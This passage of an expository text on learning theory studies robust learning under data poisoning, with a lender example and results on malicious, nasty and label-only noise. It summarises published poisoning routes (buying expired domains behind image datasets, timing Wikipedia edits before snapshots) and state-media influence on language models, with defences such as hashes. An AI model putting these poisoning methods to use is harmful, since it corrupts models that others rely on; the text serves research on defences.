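They found that every learnable class passes this test if an oblivious attacker can only add data. Their algorithm goes through the large subsets of the sample, at least one of which contains none of the attacker's examples. It runs the ordinary learner on each subset and chooses among the resulting estimates with a standard statistical procedure. The error is at most 2η plus an amount that shrinks with more data. This shows that the data contain enough information to reach that error, but it doesn't provide a practical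 way to do so. Nobody could run the algorithm on the lender's file, because the number of ways to choose 9,000 records out of 10,000 has more than 1,400 digits.

If the attacker can remove data, some learnable classes can't be learned robustly. Ben-David and colleagues' proof starts from the uniform distributions over finite sets of whole numbers, a class that no finite sample is enough to learn. A learner who has seen 1,000 different numbers from such a set can't tell whether the set contains a few thousand numbers or many billions, or what the unseen ones are.

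They then made the class learnable by giving each distribution a tag, one extra point that appears in no other distribution of the class. A learner who sees the tag knows the entire distribution. The tag is rare, but it will turn up in a large enough sample. If an attacker removes it, the learner again faces the original class, which can't be learned.

The proportions are what make the proof work. Each distribution in the class has a whole number j attached to it and puts its probability in three places:

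- 1 − 1/j on a point that all the distributions share,
- 1/j − 1/g(j) on the hard set of numbers,
- 1/g(j) on the tag.

The function g can be anything that grows faster than j, such as j². With j = 100, the shared point has 99% of the probability, the hard set 0.99% and the tag 0.01%. The attacker can remove the tag by removing only 0.01% of the data. Their proof implies that no sample size then guarantees an error below about 0.12%, which is 12 times η. With j = 1,000, the attacker removes one example in a million and the error can be about 125 times η. The ratio of error to η grows without limit as j increases, so no constant multiple of η can serve as a guaranteed bound on the error.

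"Unlearnable" therefore has a narrow meaning here. It means that the damage is no longer proportional to the attacker's effort. With j = 100, a learner who ignores the hard set and always answers "the shared point" is still off by only 1%.

Classifiers avoid this problem because of how theorists measure their error. Missing inputs can raise a classifier's error by at most their own probability, and the remaining inputs are still enough to learn the labels of inputs like them. In Ben-David and colleagues' class, however, the missing point carried information about all the others. They also proved that removal is the harder half of the problem, in that any class that stays learnable when an attacker removes data stays learnable when the attacker both removes and adds data, though with a larger constant.

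### Adding data after seeing the sample

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that Ben-David and colleagues' result on added data doesn't hold for adaptive attackers. Ben-David and colleagues had left the question open, though they thought the 2022 work of Blanc and colleagues gave some reason for optimism. The class with the tags is again the counterexample, and this time the attacker leaves the true tag in place and adds a false one.

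An oblivious attacker can add false tags too, but must choose them before seeing the sample. Suppose the true set has a billion numbers and the false tag names a set that contains only half of them. About half of the numbers in the sample will then fall outside the false set, and the learner can reject the tag. An adaptive attacker first sees which numbers are in the sample, then adds the tag of a smaller set that contains all of them. The learner then has two tags that both fit the data.

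The general argument shows that if an attacker can make samples from two distributions identical by removing data, he can also do it by adding data. Take a sample from each distribution, and suppose that removing some examples from each would leave the same core. An attacker who can only add examples gives each sample the ones he would have removed from the other. Both samples then consist of the core and both sets of extra examples, so the learner can't tell which distribution produced the sample.

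Lechner and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with the finding that subsampling neutralises adaptive attackers who add data. The sample size that subsampling needs depends on the number of possible inputs, which is infinite in their class because an input can be any whole number. They call their problem "somewhat contrived". A loan record takes up a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible records and the earlier finding still applies.

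### Web pages that change after someone has checked them

Someone who wants to alter a public data set usually lacks the complete control that a credit bureau has over its file. But in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two situations in which an outsider can replace chosen examples.

The first concerns large collections of captioned images. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the compilers often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images again. The images can change in the meantime. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and decide what appears at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues studied ten data sets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on lapsed domains, with the highest shares in the three oldest sets. They estimated that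 $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten.

The second situation concerns Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If someone alters an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it, the alteration stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict the snapshot times well enough to poison 6.5% of English articles this way. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They expected account blocks and edit limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

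Both attackers resemble the nasty adversary more than the malicious one, because they can read the list or the encyclopedia before choosing which examples to replace, and each replacement removes a clean example. The image attacker, however, is limited to domain names that are for sale. He also can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, so he controls the inputs but not the labels, the reverse of a label-only attacker.

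A noise rate of 0.01% would hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues showed that it can still matter to an attacker who wants the model to mislabel a particular image. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a collection of 400 million, about one in 400,000, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of their trials, the model gave the chosen image the wrong label they wanted.

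The researchers did not poison any data that other people used, and they did not edit Wikipedia. They bought a few expired domain names, returned an error message to every request for an image, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They also searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none. In one collection, a single website had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

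### What changed after the warning

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten data sets what they had found. Six of the sets now come with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to discard any image that doesn't match its hash.

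This check takes away one of the nasty attacker's two powers, which makes him a subtractive attacker. He can still spoil an image, but the downloader throws it away, so the only effect is to remove a clean example.

The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images that one collection listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and even an ordinary change, such as a website resizing its pictures, is enough to alter a hash. A developer who requires matching hashes loses more than 60% of the available images, and probably not at random, since some kinds of website process their pictures more than others. Three large collections published in 2023, after the first version of the paper, came without hashes.

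Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with the snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that a day's delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Neither these changes nor hashing would protect a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted earlier copy and no editors to review changes.

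### Censored encyclopedias

Governments have removed and altered text on a much larger scale than any known poisoning attack. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) examines how this affects word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. Programs that process language often start from embeddings that someone else has trained on an online encyclopedia.

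The two large Chinese-language encyclopedias are Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, which has shrunk its audience and helped Baidu Baike grow. Edits to Wikipedia appear immediately, whereas a reviewer has to approve edits to Baidu Baike first. Yang and Roberts write that this advance review affects both which pages exist and how their authors write them. So compared with an uncensored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike has some content removed and some altered, which are the two parts of nasty noise.

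Developers nevertheless have good reasons to use the censored source. It is much larger than Chinese Wikipedia, and embeddings trained on it do better on certain tasks. Developers face the same testing problem as the lender. A developer who compares the two sources on ordinary language tasks may well choose the censored one, because those tasks don't cover the subjects that the censor removed.

### State media and large language models

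The most extensive evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six studies. The researchers searched public training sets for state-coordinated text, then ran pretraining experiments, tested commercial models, and compared countries.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the comparison, which covered 38 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, then the latest model in ChatGPT, about each country's politics, once in the country's language and once in English. They counted how often the answer in the local language was more favorable to those in power. This happened more often for countries with less open media.

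Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Languages differ in more than the press freedom of the countries where people speak them. Models train on far less Turkmen than English, for example, and people who write about politics in a language may sincerely think better of their government than foreigners do. The pretraining experiments are useful here because researchers who control the training text can change it and observe the effect on the model, which they can't do with GPT-5.5.

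The noise rate is harder to specify. The noise models assume a clean distribution D and a correct label for every input. For a censored country, D would have to be the text people would have written without censorship, which nobody has. There is also no correct degree of warmth towards a government against which to measure a model's error. The idea that removal makes the remaining data unrepresentative still applies here, but the bound of (1 − η)ε + η can't be calculated.

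### Damage without intent to harm a model

The NIST catalogue defines poisoning as the act of an adversary, and several of these cases have no adversary in that sense. The speculator replaced pictures with advertisements to earn money from visitors, and websites resize their images to load faster. Chinese censors act deliberately, but the rules for online encyclopedias target human readers, and the effect on word embeddings is a by-product. Waight and colleagues use the term "institutional influence" for the way state-controlled media shape models by producing training data.

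The mathematical guarantees don't depend on why data was removed. An algorithm that can cope with the worst possible removal of 10% of its data can also cope with an accidental removal of 10%. But the damage from censorship is weak evidence of what a deliberate attacker could do with the same power, because a censor who isn't trying to harm a model has no reason to pick the examples whose removal would hurt it most.

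Intent may also appear later. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media to shape what language models write. A government acting on this incentive might not need to change what it publishes, so the training text alone might not reveal that the government's purpose had changed.

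## How much error an attacker can force

The earlier examples gave an attacker control of a tenth of the lender's file and followed one plan at a time. Theorists have also worked out the most error any plan can force. In each noise model, this maximum is roughly a small multiple of the noise rate η, and some learner can keep its error to that level if it has enough data.

### Two rules that produce the same file

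Suppose that some applicants have no credit history, so their records all look alike. A cut-off of 620 works for everybody else, so the lender only has to choose between two rules, one that predicts repayment for applicants without a history and one that predicts default. The two rules differ at a single input, whose probability p is the share of applicants without a history.

Under malicious noise, genuine records of these applicants make up a share (1 − η)p of the file, and they all carry the same label. The attacker uses every record he controls to invent more applicants without a history, with the opposite label. His records make up a share η of the file, so the genuine and the invented ones balance when

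(1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η).

At η = 0.1, p is one ninth. The lender's 10,000 records then include about 1,000 genuine applicants without a history and 1,000 invented ones, and their labels look like fair coin tosses. The file would look the same if the other rule were true and the attacker had used the opposite labels, so more records would not help the lender tell which rule is true. Whichever prediction the lender makes for these applicants, it would be wrong about all of them under one of the two rules. No learner that gives fixed answers can therefore guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% here.

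Choosing one of the rules by coin toss during training and then keeping it doesn't help. That learner is wrong about all of these applicants with probability one half, whereas PAC learning allows failure with probability at most δ, which is normally far below one half.

Kearns and Li stated the bound in reverse, as a limit that the noise rate must stay below for a learner to achieve error ε. Solving the equation above for η gives ε/(1 + ε), so a lender who wants 90% accuracy needs a noise rate below 9.1%. The argument only needs the class of rules to contain two that disagree about one input and agree about another, and even the simple cut-offs include such a pair.

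The credit bureau can do this to a larger group. Let p = 2η, so that at η = 0.1 about 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants have no history. The bureau tosses a fair coin for each of their records and flips the label if it lands heads. This changes about 1,000 labels, and the number of changes has exactly the binomial distribution that nasty noise requires. Again, their labels are fair coin tosses whichever rule is true, so a learner with fixed answers may be wrong on 20% of applicants. This is the 2η bound that Bshouty and colleagues proved. The bureau changed only labels, so the bound also holds for label-only noise.

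### A file with only one kind of label

An attacker can force much more error if the lender keeps only the records of repaid loans. Kearns and Li showed this with an attack that uses many rules instead of two.

Suppose there are 20 unusual types of applicant, and exactly one of them always defaults. In the file of repaid loans, each of the other 19 types makes up 1% of the records. The attacker invents repaid loans for the bad type until it also makes up 1%. The lender now sees 20 equally common types and has no evidence about which one is bad. Refusing all 20 would turn away about 19% of the people who would have repaid, while accepting all 20 may let in every defaulter. A guess about which type is bad would be right only one time in 20.

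For rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, Kearns and Li's bound on the noise rate a learner can tolerate is ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of conditions the rule could use. With 20 possible conditions and a noise rate of 1%, the lender can't guarantee an error below 19%. The bound doesn't apply to a lender who also has records of defaults, because genuine records of the bad type would then count against the invented ones.

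### Why ERM reaches the limits

With both kinds of label available, ERM gets down to the two-rule limits, and simple counting is enough to show it.

Suppose a file contains 9,000 genuine records and 1,000 false ones added by malicious noise. No genuine record contradicts the true rule, so the true rule disagrees with at most 1,000 records. ERM picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, so its choice also disagrees with at most 1,000. In the worst case, the chosen rule is wrong about 1,000 of the 9,000 genuine records, an error rate of 11.1%, or η/(1 − η). The genuine records are independent draws from D, so with enough of them no rule's true error is much higher than its error on the genuine records.

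Under nasty noise, the rule that ERM chooses disagrees with at most 1,000 records in the file the lender receives. That file differs in 1,000 places from the original, before the bureau changed it, so the rule disagrees with at most 2,000 of the 10,000 original records. Because those records were an honest sample, the rule's error is at most about 2η.

Kearns and Li's theorem gives a looser bound than this count. They proved that if η is below ε/4, a rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample has error below ε. At a noise rate of 10%, this guarantees only that the error is below about 40%. Later papers nevertheless credit them with the exact limit. Bshouty and colleagues proved that when the VC dimension is finite, a polynomial number of examples is enough to reach any error above 2η, but they warned that their algorithm may not be efficient.

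Tolerating a noise rate close to the limit takes a lot of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) shows that ERM needs a sample on the order of dε/Δ², where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the gap between the actual noise rate and the bound of ε/(1 + ε). A lender who wants 90% accuracy and faces a noise rate of 8.1% has a gap of about one percentage point. If the noise rate rises to 9%, the gap shrinks to about a tenth of a point and ERM needs roughly 100 times as many records. The paper also shows that other methods can learn from fewer examples than ERM.

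### Predicting a probability

The two-rule argument assumes that the lender must give one fixed answer for applicants without a history. A randomised hypothesis can instead predict repayment with probability one half. It is then wrong for half of these applicants whichever rule is true, so its error is p/2, whereas a fixed answer could have an error of p.

No other probability gives a lower worst-case error. A hypothesis that predicts repayment with probability q has error pq if these applicants default and p(1 − q) if they repay. These errors add up to p, so the larger is at least p/2. The attack therefore still forces an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and η under nasty noise.

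Tossing a coin gives the lender a kind of insurance. At η = 0.1, a lender with fixed answers is wrong about either nobody or 11.1% of applicants, while one that tosses a coin is wrong about 5.6% for certain. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) argues that a probability is the natural output here because the attacker has made the labels random, and compares it with a weather forecast. A lender can also act on a probability without tossing a coin, for instance by offering a smaller loan.

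A fixed rule can sometimes achieve the same reduction in error. If the true cut-off could be 620 or 660, for example, the lender can use 640, which divides the 40 different scores in between. It can't divide applicants without a history, because they are all the same input. Blanc shows that the only obstacle is inputs like this one, which have a large probability of their own. Without them, a learner can toss the coin once for each input, keep the results as fixed answers, and rely on the results to average out over the many inputs.

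For a long time nobody knew whether a practical learner could match the lower bound for randomised hypotheses. Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had a method that came arbitrarily close under malicious noise, but it needed more examples than there are possible inputs. With a reasonable amount of data, they could only get the error down to 6/7 of η/(1 − η), and the method for doing so required solving a hard combinatorial problem. Blanc's algorithm gets the error down to within ε of half of η/(1 − η), where ε is now the small excess over the limit, using a number of examples proportional to d/ε².

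### A condition that covers every possible truth

Blanc's learner for malicious noise can't tell which records are false. It looks for a hypothesis that would be good enough whichever rule in the class C turned out to be true. For every rule c, it requires that

expected errors on the records c gets right ≤ ½ · (number of records c gets wrong).

The true rule gets only false records wrong, so for the lender the right-hand side is at most 500. Because the true rule gets every genuine record right, the hypothesis makes at most 500 expected errors on the 9,000 genuine records, an error rate of at most 5.6%, or ½ · η/(1 − η).

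Blanc writes the condition as a loss, a number that the learner tries to keep at or below zero. Labels y are +1 or −1, and h(x) is a number from −1 to 1, where the hypothesis predicts +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. The loss for a rule c is the average over the file of

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c gets a record right, this expression equals four times the chance that the hypothesis gets it wrong. If c gets the record wrong, the expression equals −2 whatever the hypothesis predicts. So the average is at most zero exactly when the condition holds for c.

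The difficulty is satisfying the condition for every rule at once. The loss is linear in h, so Blanc can apply the minimax theorem from game theory. In this game, an opponent chooses a mixture of rules, and a learner who knows the mixture replies with a hypothesis. If the learner has a good reply to every mixture, the theorem guarantees that a single hypothesis is good against all the rules.

The learner can easily reply to a known mixture by somewhat exaggerating the majority vote of its rules on each input. If 60% of the votes are for "repaid", the learner can predict "repaid" with any probability from 67% to 75%. Blanc achieves this by taking the majority vote of seven rules drawn from the mixture 16 times out of 19, and following a single drawn rule the other three times. For a 60% vote, this gives a probability of about 69%.

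The minimax theorem only guarantees that a good hypothesis exists. To find one, the algorithm starts with any rule and uses ERM to look for the rule that violates the condition most. It adds that rule to the mixture and repeats, for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. In each search, a record that the current hypothesis is sure to get wrong counts three times as much as one that it is sure to get right. The algorithm is efficient only if ERM is efficient, which is not the case for many classes.

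### Why the learner needs votes

Blanc proves that no learner can reach the optimal errors by picking one rule from C at random instead of taking a majority vote.

Suppose C contains ten rules, one for each of ten regions, and each rule says that loans default only in its region. The file contains 1,000 repaid loans from each region and no defaults. With malicious noise at 10%, this can happen if nobody from the bad region applies and the attacker invents all 1,000 of its records. A learner that picks one of the ten rules at random will pick a wrong region nine times out of ten, and will then be wrong about one ninth of the real applicants. Its expected error is therefore 10%, well above the limit of 5.6%.

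A vote among seven rules that each name a different region predicts repayment everywhere, which is correct for every applicant, but no rule in C makes that prediction. Votes of seven rules have VC dimension at most a constant multiple of d, so they are only moderately more flexible than single rules, and the learner doesn't need vastly more data.

### Nasty noise adds the removed records

The same algorithm also works against the bureau, but with a higher error. It makes at most 500 expected errors on the 9,000 records that the bureau left alone, and it might be wrong about all 1,000 that the bureau replaced. That adds up to at most 1,500 of the original 10,000, or 1.5η. A general conversion from malicious to nasty noise, which Blanc and colleagues had published earlier, gives the same figure.

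Before this result, the best lower bound for randomised hypotheses under nasty noise was η, from the two-rule argument. Blanc uses an attack that combines falsifying with hiding to show that the true limit in distribution-independent learning is 1.5η.

In the lender's version, about 10% of applicants have no history and another 10% are seasonal workers. The rest belong to 800 small occupations with about ten applicants each, and the class C is rich enough to label every group either way. The bureau does two things:

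- It removes nearly all of the 1,000 seasonal workers and leaves about ten, with the wrong label, so that they look like one more small occupation.
- It fills the gap with invented applicants who have no history, labelled so that this group's outcomes become fair coin tosses.

The lender is then wrong about half of the applicants without a history, which adds 5% to its error. It also accepts the label on the seasonal workers, which adds another 10%. It has no reason to doubt that label, because the file contains 801 small groups that all look equally trustworthy. If it distrusted all of them and guessed, it would be wrong about half of the 80% of applicants whose labels are genuine. The two errors total 15%, or 1.5η. The exact bound is lower by an amount that shrinks as d grows.

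### A trusted sample of inputs

The attack works only if the lender can't check the file against its own application forms, which would show that seasonal workers are missing. A lender with the forms can predict repayment with probability one half for both doubtful groups, so it is wrong about half of each, for an error of 10%, or η.

Blanc proves that η is achievable in general for fixed-distribution learning. The method estimates, for each rule c, how much of the file the bureau must have corrupted if c is true. There are two kinds of evidence. Every record that contradicts c must be false. And if some kind of applicant is more common in the file than in D, the bureau must have added records of that kind or removed others. To combine them, the learner uses tests that flag certain inputs, and calculates

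(share of the file that contradicts c or gets flagged) − (share of D that gets flagged).

The estimate for c is the highest value over all the tests. A test that flags everyone except seasonal workers flags 99.9% of the lender's file but only 90% of real applicants, so about 10% of the file must be corrupt whichever rule is true. The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose disagreement with each rule is no larger than the estimate for that rule. The bureau corrupted at most a fraction η of the file, so the estimate for the true rule can't be much above η, and the hypothesis has an error of at most about η.

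The learner can use a sample of genuine inputs instead of a full description of D. The sample needs no labels, so a lender can use applications whose outcome it doesn't know yet. But it must contain on the order of d/ε⁴ inputs, compared with d/ε² labelled records, and be out of the bureau's reach. Blanc leaves open whether any computationally efficient algorithm can reach η in this setting, even with ERM available.

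Trusted inputs don't change the 2η limit for fixed answers. In the two-rule attack, the bureau leaves every input unchanged, so comparing the inputs with D reveals nothing unusual.

### Label-only noise and fairness

If an attacker can change only labels, the learner can still trust the inputs. In this setting, Blanc achieves an error of η without knowing D, using an algorithm that is efficient if empirical risk minimization (ERM) is. The algorithm must find a hypothesis that disagrees with each rule c on no more of the training data than the labels do. The labels disagree with the true rule on at most about a share η of the data, so the hypothesis does too.

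Blanc shows that under agnostic noise, the oblivious counterpart of this model, the requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness. If the class C describes a set of groups, multiaccuracy means that the average prediction for each group is close to that group's average label. Researchers proposed it to stop classifiers from being systematically wrong about protected groups, but it also protects against falsified labels.

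Papers on agnostic learning often claim that ERM is already optimal at η. This is consistent with the 2η limit for fixed answers, because ERM's error is about η when errors are counted as disagreements with the corrupted labels, but can be twice as high when measured against the true labels. Error against the true labels is the relevant measure for poisoning, since a lender cares about who will actually repay.

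### One file with two best predictions

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is optimal under malicious, nasty and label-only noise when the learner outputs a deterministic hypothesis. If the hypothesis can be randomised, no single method is optimal under all three. Blanc proves this with a dataset that requires different predictions depending on which type of adversary corrupted it.

Suppose 3,000 of the lender's 10,000 records are for applicants without a history, of whom 2,000 appear as "repaid" and 1,000 as "defaulted". Let q be the repayment probability the learner predicts for these applicants.

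With malicious noise at a rate of 10%, the attacker may have invented the 1,000 defaults. In that case, these applicants really make up 2,000 of 9,000, or 22.2%, and all of them repay. The learner's error is then 22.2% · (1 − q), so q must be at least 3/4 to keep the error within the 5.6% limit.

Alternatively, all 3,000 might really have defaulted, and an attacker who can change only labels might have reversed 2,000 of their labels, a noise rate of 20%. Then the error is 30% · q, so q must be at most 2/3 to keep the error within the 20% limit.

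No q meets both requirements, so an algorithm that has only the file can't be optimal against both attackers. A lender has to decide which kind of attacker worries it more. If the lender can't decide, the malicious-noise learner is a reasonable choice, because its error is at most about 1.5η under nasty and label-only noise, which is still lower than the 2η of fixed answers.

### The limits at noise rates of 1% and 10%

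| Attack | Predictions | Limit | η = 1% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Fixed | η/(1 − η) | 0.01/0.99 = 1.01% | 0.1/0.9 = 11.1% |
| Malicious noise | Randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) | ½ × 1.01% = 0.51% | ½ × 11.1% = 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution | Fixed | 2η | 2 × 1% = 2% | 2 × 10% = 20% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution | Randomised | 1.5η | 1.5 × 1% = 1.5% | 1.5 × 10% = 15% |
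| Nasty noise, known distribution | Fixed | 2η | 2 × 1% = 2% | 2 × 10% = 20% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% |
| Label-only noise | Fixed | 2η | 2 × 1% = 2% | 2 × 10% = 20% |
| Label-only noise | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% |

Choosing which records to corrupt lets an attacker force about twice as much error when predictions are fixed, and nearly three times as much when they are randomised and the distribution is unknown.

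A hypothesis that ignores the data and tosses a coin for every applicant has an error of 50%, so the randomised limits matter only below that. Under nasty noise with an unknown distribution, the limit reaches 50% when the attacker controls a third of the file. In the other three cases, it reaches 50% when the attacker controls half.

### Worst cases and averages

Every figure in the table is a worst case over the distribution D and the true rule. The attacker can force 20% error only if a suitable group makes up 20% of applicants and the lender has no other information about that group. Suppose the lender knows that the true cut-off lies between 600 and 630, and that only 3% of applicants score in that range. Then any cut-off in the range misclassifies at most 3% of applicants, even if the attacker controls half the file.

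The limits can also be too optimistic for a real learner because they assume unlimited data and computing time. Even the best efficient algorithm may have a larger error.

Like the bound for withheld records, the limits apply only to the average error, so they don't protect a small group or a single applicant. In the image experiment by Carlini and colleagues, 2η was only 0.0005%. A model could meet that limit and still be certain to mislabel the one image the attacker targeted.

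## Whether choosing what to corrupt defeats efficient learners

If computing time is unlimited, an attacker who can choose which records to corrupt roughly doubles the lowest error that a learner with fixed answers can guarantee, and ERM achieves that error. But ERM may have to check every rule in the class. If a rule consists of 100 yes-or-no settings, there are 2^100 rules, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

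Efficient algorithms avoid this search by exploiting structure in the class. Such an algorithm might still learn when an attacker adds false records, but fail when the attacker also chooses which genuine records to remove. Blanc and colleagues therefore asked whether every class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise.

They found that the answer is yes for distribution-independent learning. For fixed-distribution learning it is no, provided that a standard assumption of cryptography holds.

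Two older techniques work under malicious noise, but nobody had shown that either works under nasty noise, which gave some reason to expect that nasty noise would be harder everywhere. The first, from Kearns and Li, adapts any efficient algorithm that learns from m clean examples to tolerate a malicious noise rate of about (ln m)/m. For the 116 records that the lender needs to fit a cut-off, this is about 4%. At that rate, only about one in 128 random batches of 116 records has no false ones, but the lender can train on several hundred batches and keep the hypothesis that does best on further records. The second is boosting, which combines many rules that are each slightly better than a coin toss into one accurate rule. Rocco Servedio, one of Blanc's co-authors, had earlier devised a form of boosting that tolerates malicious noise.

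### Removed data looks like a different population

Suppose an efficient algorithm has error at most τ under malicious noise at rate η for every distribution D. If the credit bureau is oblivious, the learner draws from the mixture (1 − η)K + ηE, where K is the part of D that the bureau keeps and E is whatever it adds.

Huber's attacker would produce the same mixture if K were the whole population and he only added examples. A malicious attacker can also produce it by drawing from E whenever his coin comes up heads. The algorithm works for every distribution, including K, so it tolerates this attack without modification. If the bureau removes all the seasonal workers, for example, the algorithm learns to classify a population without them.

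Its hypothesis is therefore wrong about at most a share τ of K. In the worst case it is also wrong about everyone the bureau removed, as with withheld records, so

error on D ≤ τ(1 − η) + η.

The lowest possible τ for fixed answers is η/(1 − η). Putting this into the formula gives η + η = 2η, the lowest possible error under nasty noise. At a noise rate of 10%, an error of 11.1% becomes 20%. An algorithm that is optimal against the malicious attacker is therefore also optimal against the bureau. The same holds for randomised hypotheses, where the lowest possible τ is half of η/(1 − η) and the formula gives 1.5η, the limit that Blanc later established.

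### An attacker who has seen the file

An adaptive attacker reads the data before deciding what to change. Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this helps the attacker little against a learner who collects a much larger dataset and trains on a random subsample. Their theorem covers attackers who add, remove, replace or relabel data.

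This can't be proved in the obvious way, by finding for each adaptive attack one oblivious attack with the same effect on the subsample. Blanc and Valiant use coin tosses to show why. Suppose that each record is a fair toss and the attacker may change half of them. After seeing the tosses, he changes whichever side came up less often, so the file becomes all heads or all tails, with equal probability. A learner who picks two records then always gets two heads or two tails. An oblivious attacker has to commit to a single distribution, and independent draws from it can't always match and still be equally likely to be heads or tails.

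But an oblivious attacker could show the learner exactly the same pattern by tossing his own coin and then committing to either "always heads" or "always tails". An algorithm that withstands each of these two attacks also withstands a random choice between them. In general, a subsample from an adaptively corrupted dataset is almost indistinguishable from one produced by a random choice among oblivious attacks.

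The proof sorts the possible corrupted files into groups that agree on the values of some randomly chosen records. Within a group, a few other randomly chosen records are nearly independent of one another. In the coin example, fixing one record is enough, because if it is heads then all the others are too. If too many records are fixed, the groups become so specific that no oblivious attacker with the same budget could have produced them. When the file is large enough, it is possible to fix enough records to make the others nearly independent without fixing too many.

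If the original algorithm uses n examples, there are N possible records, and the learner accepts an extra failure probability of γ, then the larger file needs on the order of

n⁴ (ln N)² / γ⁴

examples. For the lender's 116 records with credit scores, and γ at 0.01, this comes to about 10^18 records, ignoring a constant factor. The lender doesn't need them, because ERM is efficient for cut-offs and copes with the bureau directly. But the figure illustrates what Huang means in the Columbia University interview when he warns that a polynomial overhead could mean far more data in practice.

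The proof may overstate how much larger the file must be, but Blanc and Valiant show that some tasks do require a much larger one. One such task is estimating how many different values a distribution produces when all of them are equally common. With a million values, 5,000 draws contain about 12 repeats, and the learner estimates the number of values from the number of repeats. An adaptive attacker who removes data can delete those dozen records, making the sample look as if it came from a far larger set, while an oblivious one can't target them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs a sample of about the square root of the number of values against the oblivious attacker, and about the full number against the adaptive one.

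Blanc and Valiant point out that if a learner has enough data to subsample, keeping the data set private makes the learner little more robust than publishing it would.

### Testing on held-back records

Because of the factor of γ⁴, the lender would need 10,000 times as many records to cut the extra chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%.

With clean data, the lender can easily become more confident of finding a good hypothesis. It can train hypotheses on separate pieces of the file and use held-back records to pick the best, and the chance that every hypothesis is bad falls exponentially with the number of pieces. Under nasty noise this method can fail completely, because the bureau sees the held-back records too before choosing what to corrupt.

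Blanc and colleagues prove this with a deliberately defective learner. In a version for the lender, the class contains only two rules, "everyone repays" and "everyone defaults", and the first is true. The learner finds the majority label in its piece of the file, and 95% of the time it returns the correct rule. The other 5% of the time, it looks for a special record containing a list of applicants and returns a hypothesis that is right about those applicants and wrong about everybody else. Genuine data never contains such a record, and without one the defective hypothesis is wrong about everyone, so testing it on the held-back records immediately reveals the defect.

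The bureau replaces some of the file with special records that list every applicant in the file, including the held-back ones. Each defective hypothesis then gets a perfect score on the test, yet is wrong about at least 99% of future applicants if the population is 100 times as large as the file. If the lender trains 100 hypotheses and about five are defective, all 100 pass the test. The lender then has to pick one at random, with a 5% chance of picking a defective one. That chance would still be 5% if the lender trained 1,000 hypotheses.

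The learner can be repaired by dropping the test. It shuffles the file, splits it into groups and trains a hypothesis on each. For each new applicant, it uses the prediction of a hypothesis picked at random. The error of this combination is the average error of the hypotheses. In the example, the lender would be wrong about roughly 5% of applicants every time, instead of having a 5% chance of being wrong about nearly all of them.

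The bureau must still be unable to make most of the hypotheses bad at once. Shuffling makes the groups' original records independent of one another, and it also makes the numbers of corrupted records in the groups independent of one another. But the bureau can make the number of corrupted records in a group depend on the group's original records, for instance by corrupting the most records in the groups where this does the most harm.

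Suppose that, with 1,000 groups, the bureau could push the average error well above its expected value 1% of the time, and that we pick a random group from one of those occasions. An event with a probability of 1% can't make 1,000 independent groups very unusual on average. Blanc and colleagues show that the distributions of the chosen group's original records and of its number of corruptions are each within 4.8 percentage points of an ordinary group's. The bureau could therefore use almost the same link against a learner that trains on just one group. That learner's expected error would then be higher than its guarantee allows, which is a contradiction.

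The number of groups only has to grow with ln(1/δ), so high confidence is practical again, but the final hypothesis is randomised. Blanc and colleagues also give a conversion that produces a deterministic hypothesis, but the data it needs grow polynomially with 1/δ. They leave open whether one method can avoid both drawbacks.

With the repair, the full conversion multiplies the error bound and the failure probability by 1.01, or any other constant above 1. Boosting and the (ln m)/m noise rate therefore carry over to nasty noise.

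All of this requires the genuine records to be drawn independently, and Huang says most real data are not. Shuffling spreads correlated records across the groups but doesn't make the groups independent.

### A secret key in the labels

Subsampling works just as well in fixed-distribution learning, but the argument that treats removal as a change of population no longer applies, because an algorithm designed for one distribution D has no guarantee on K.

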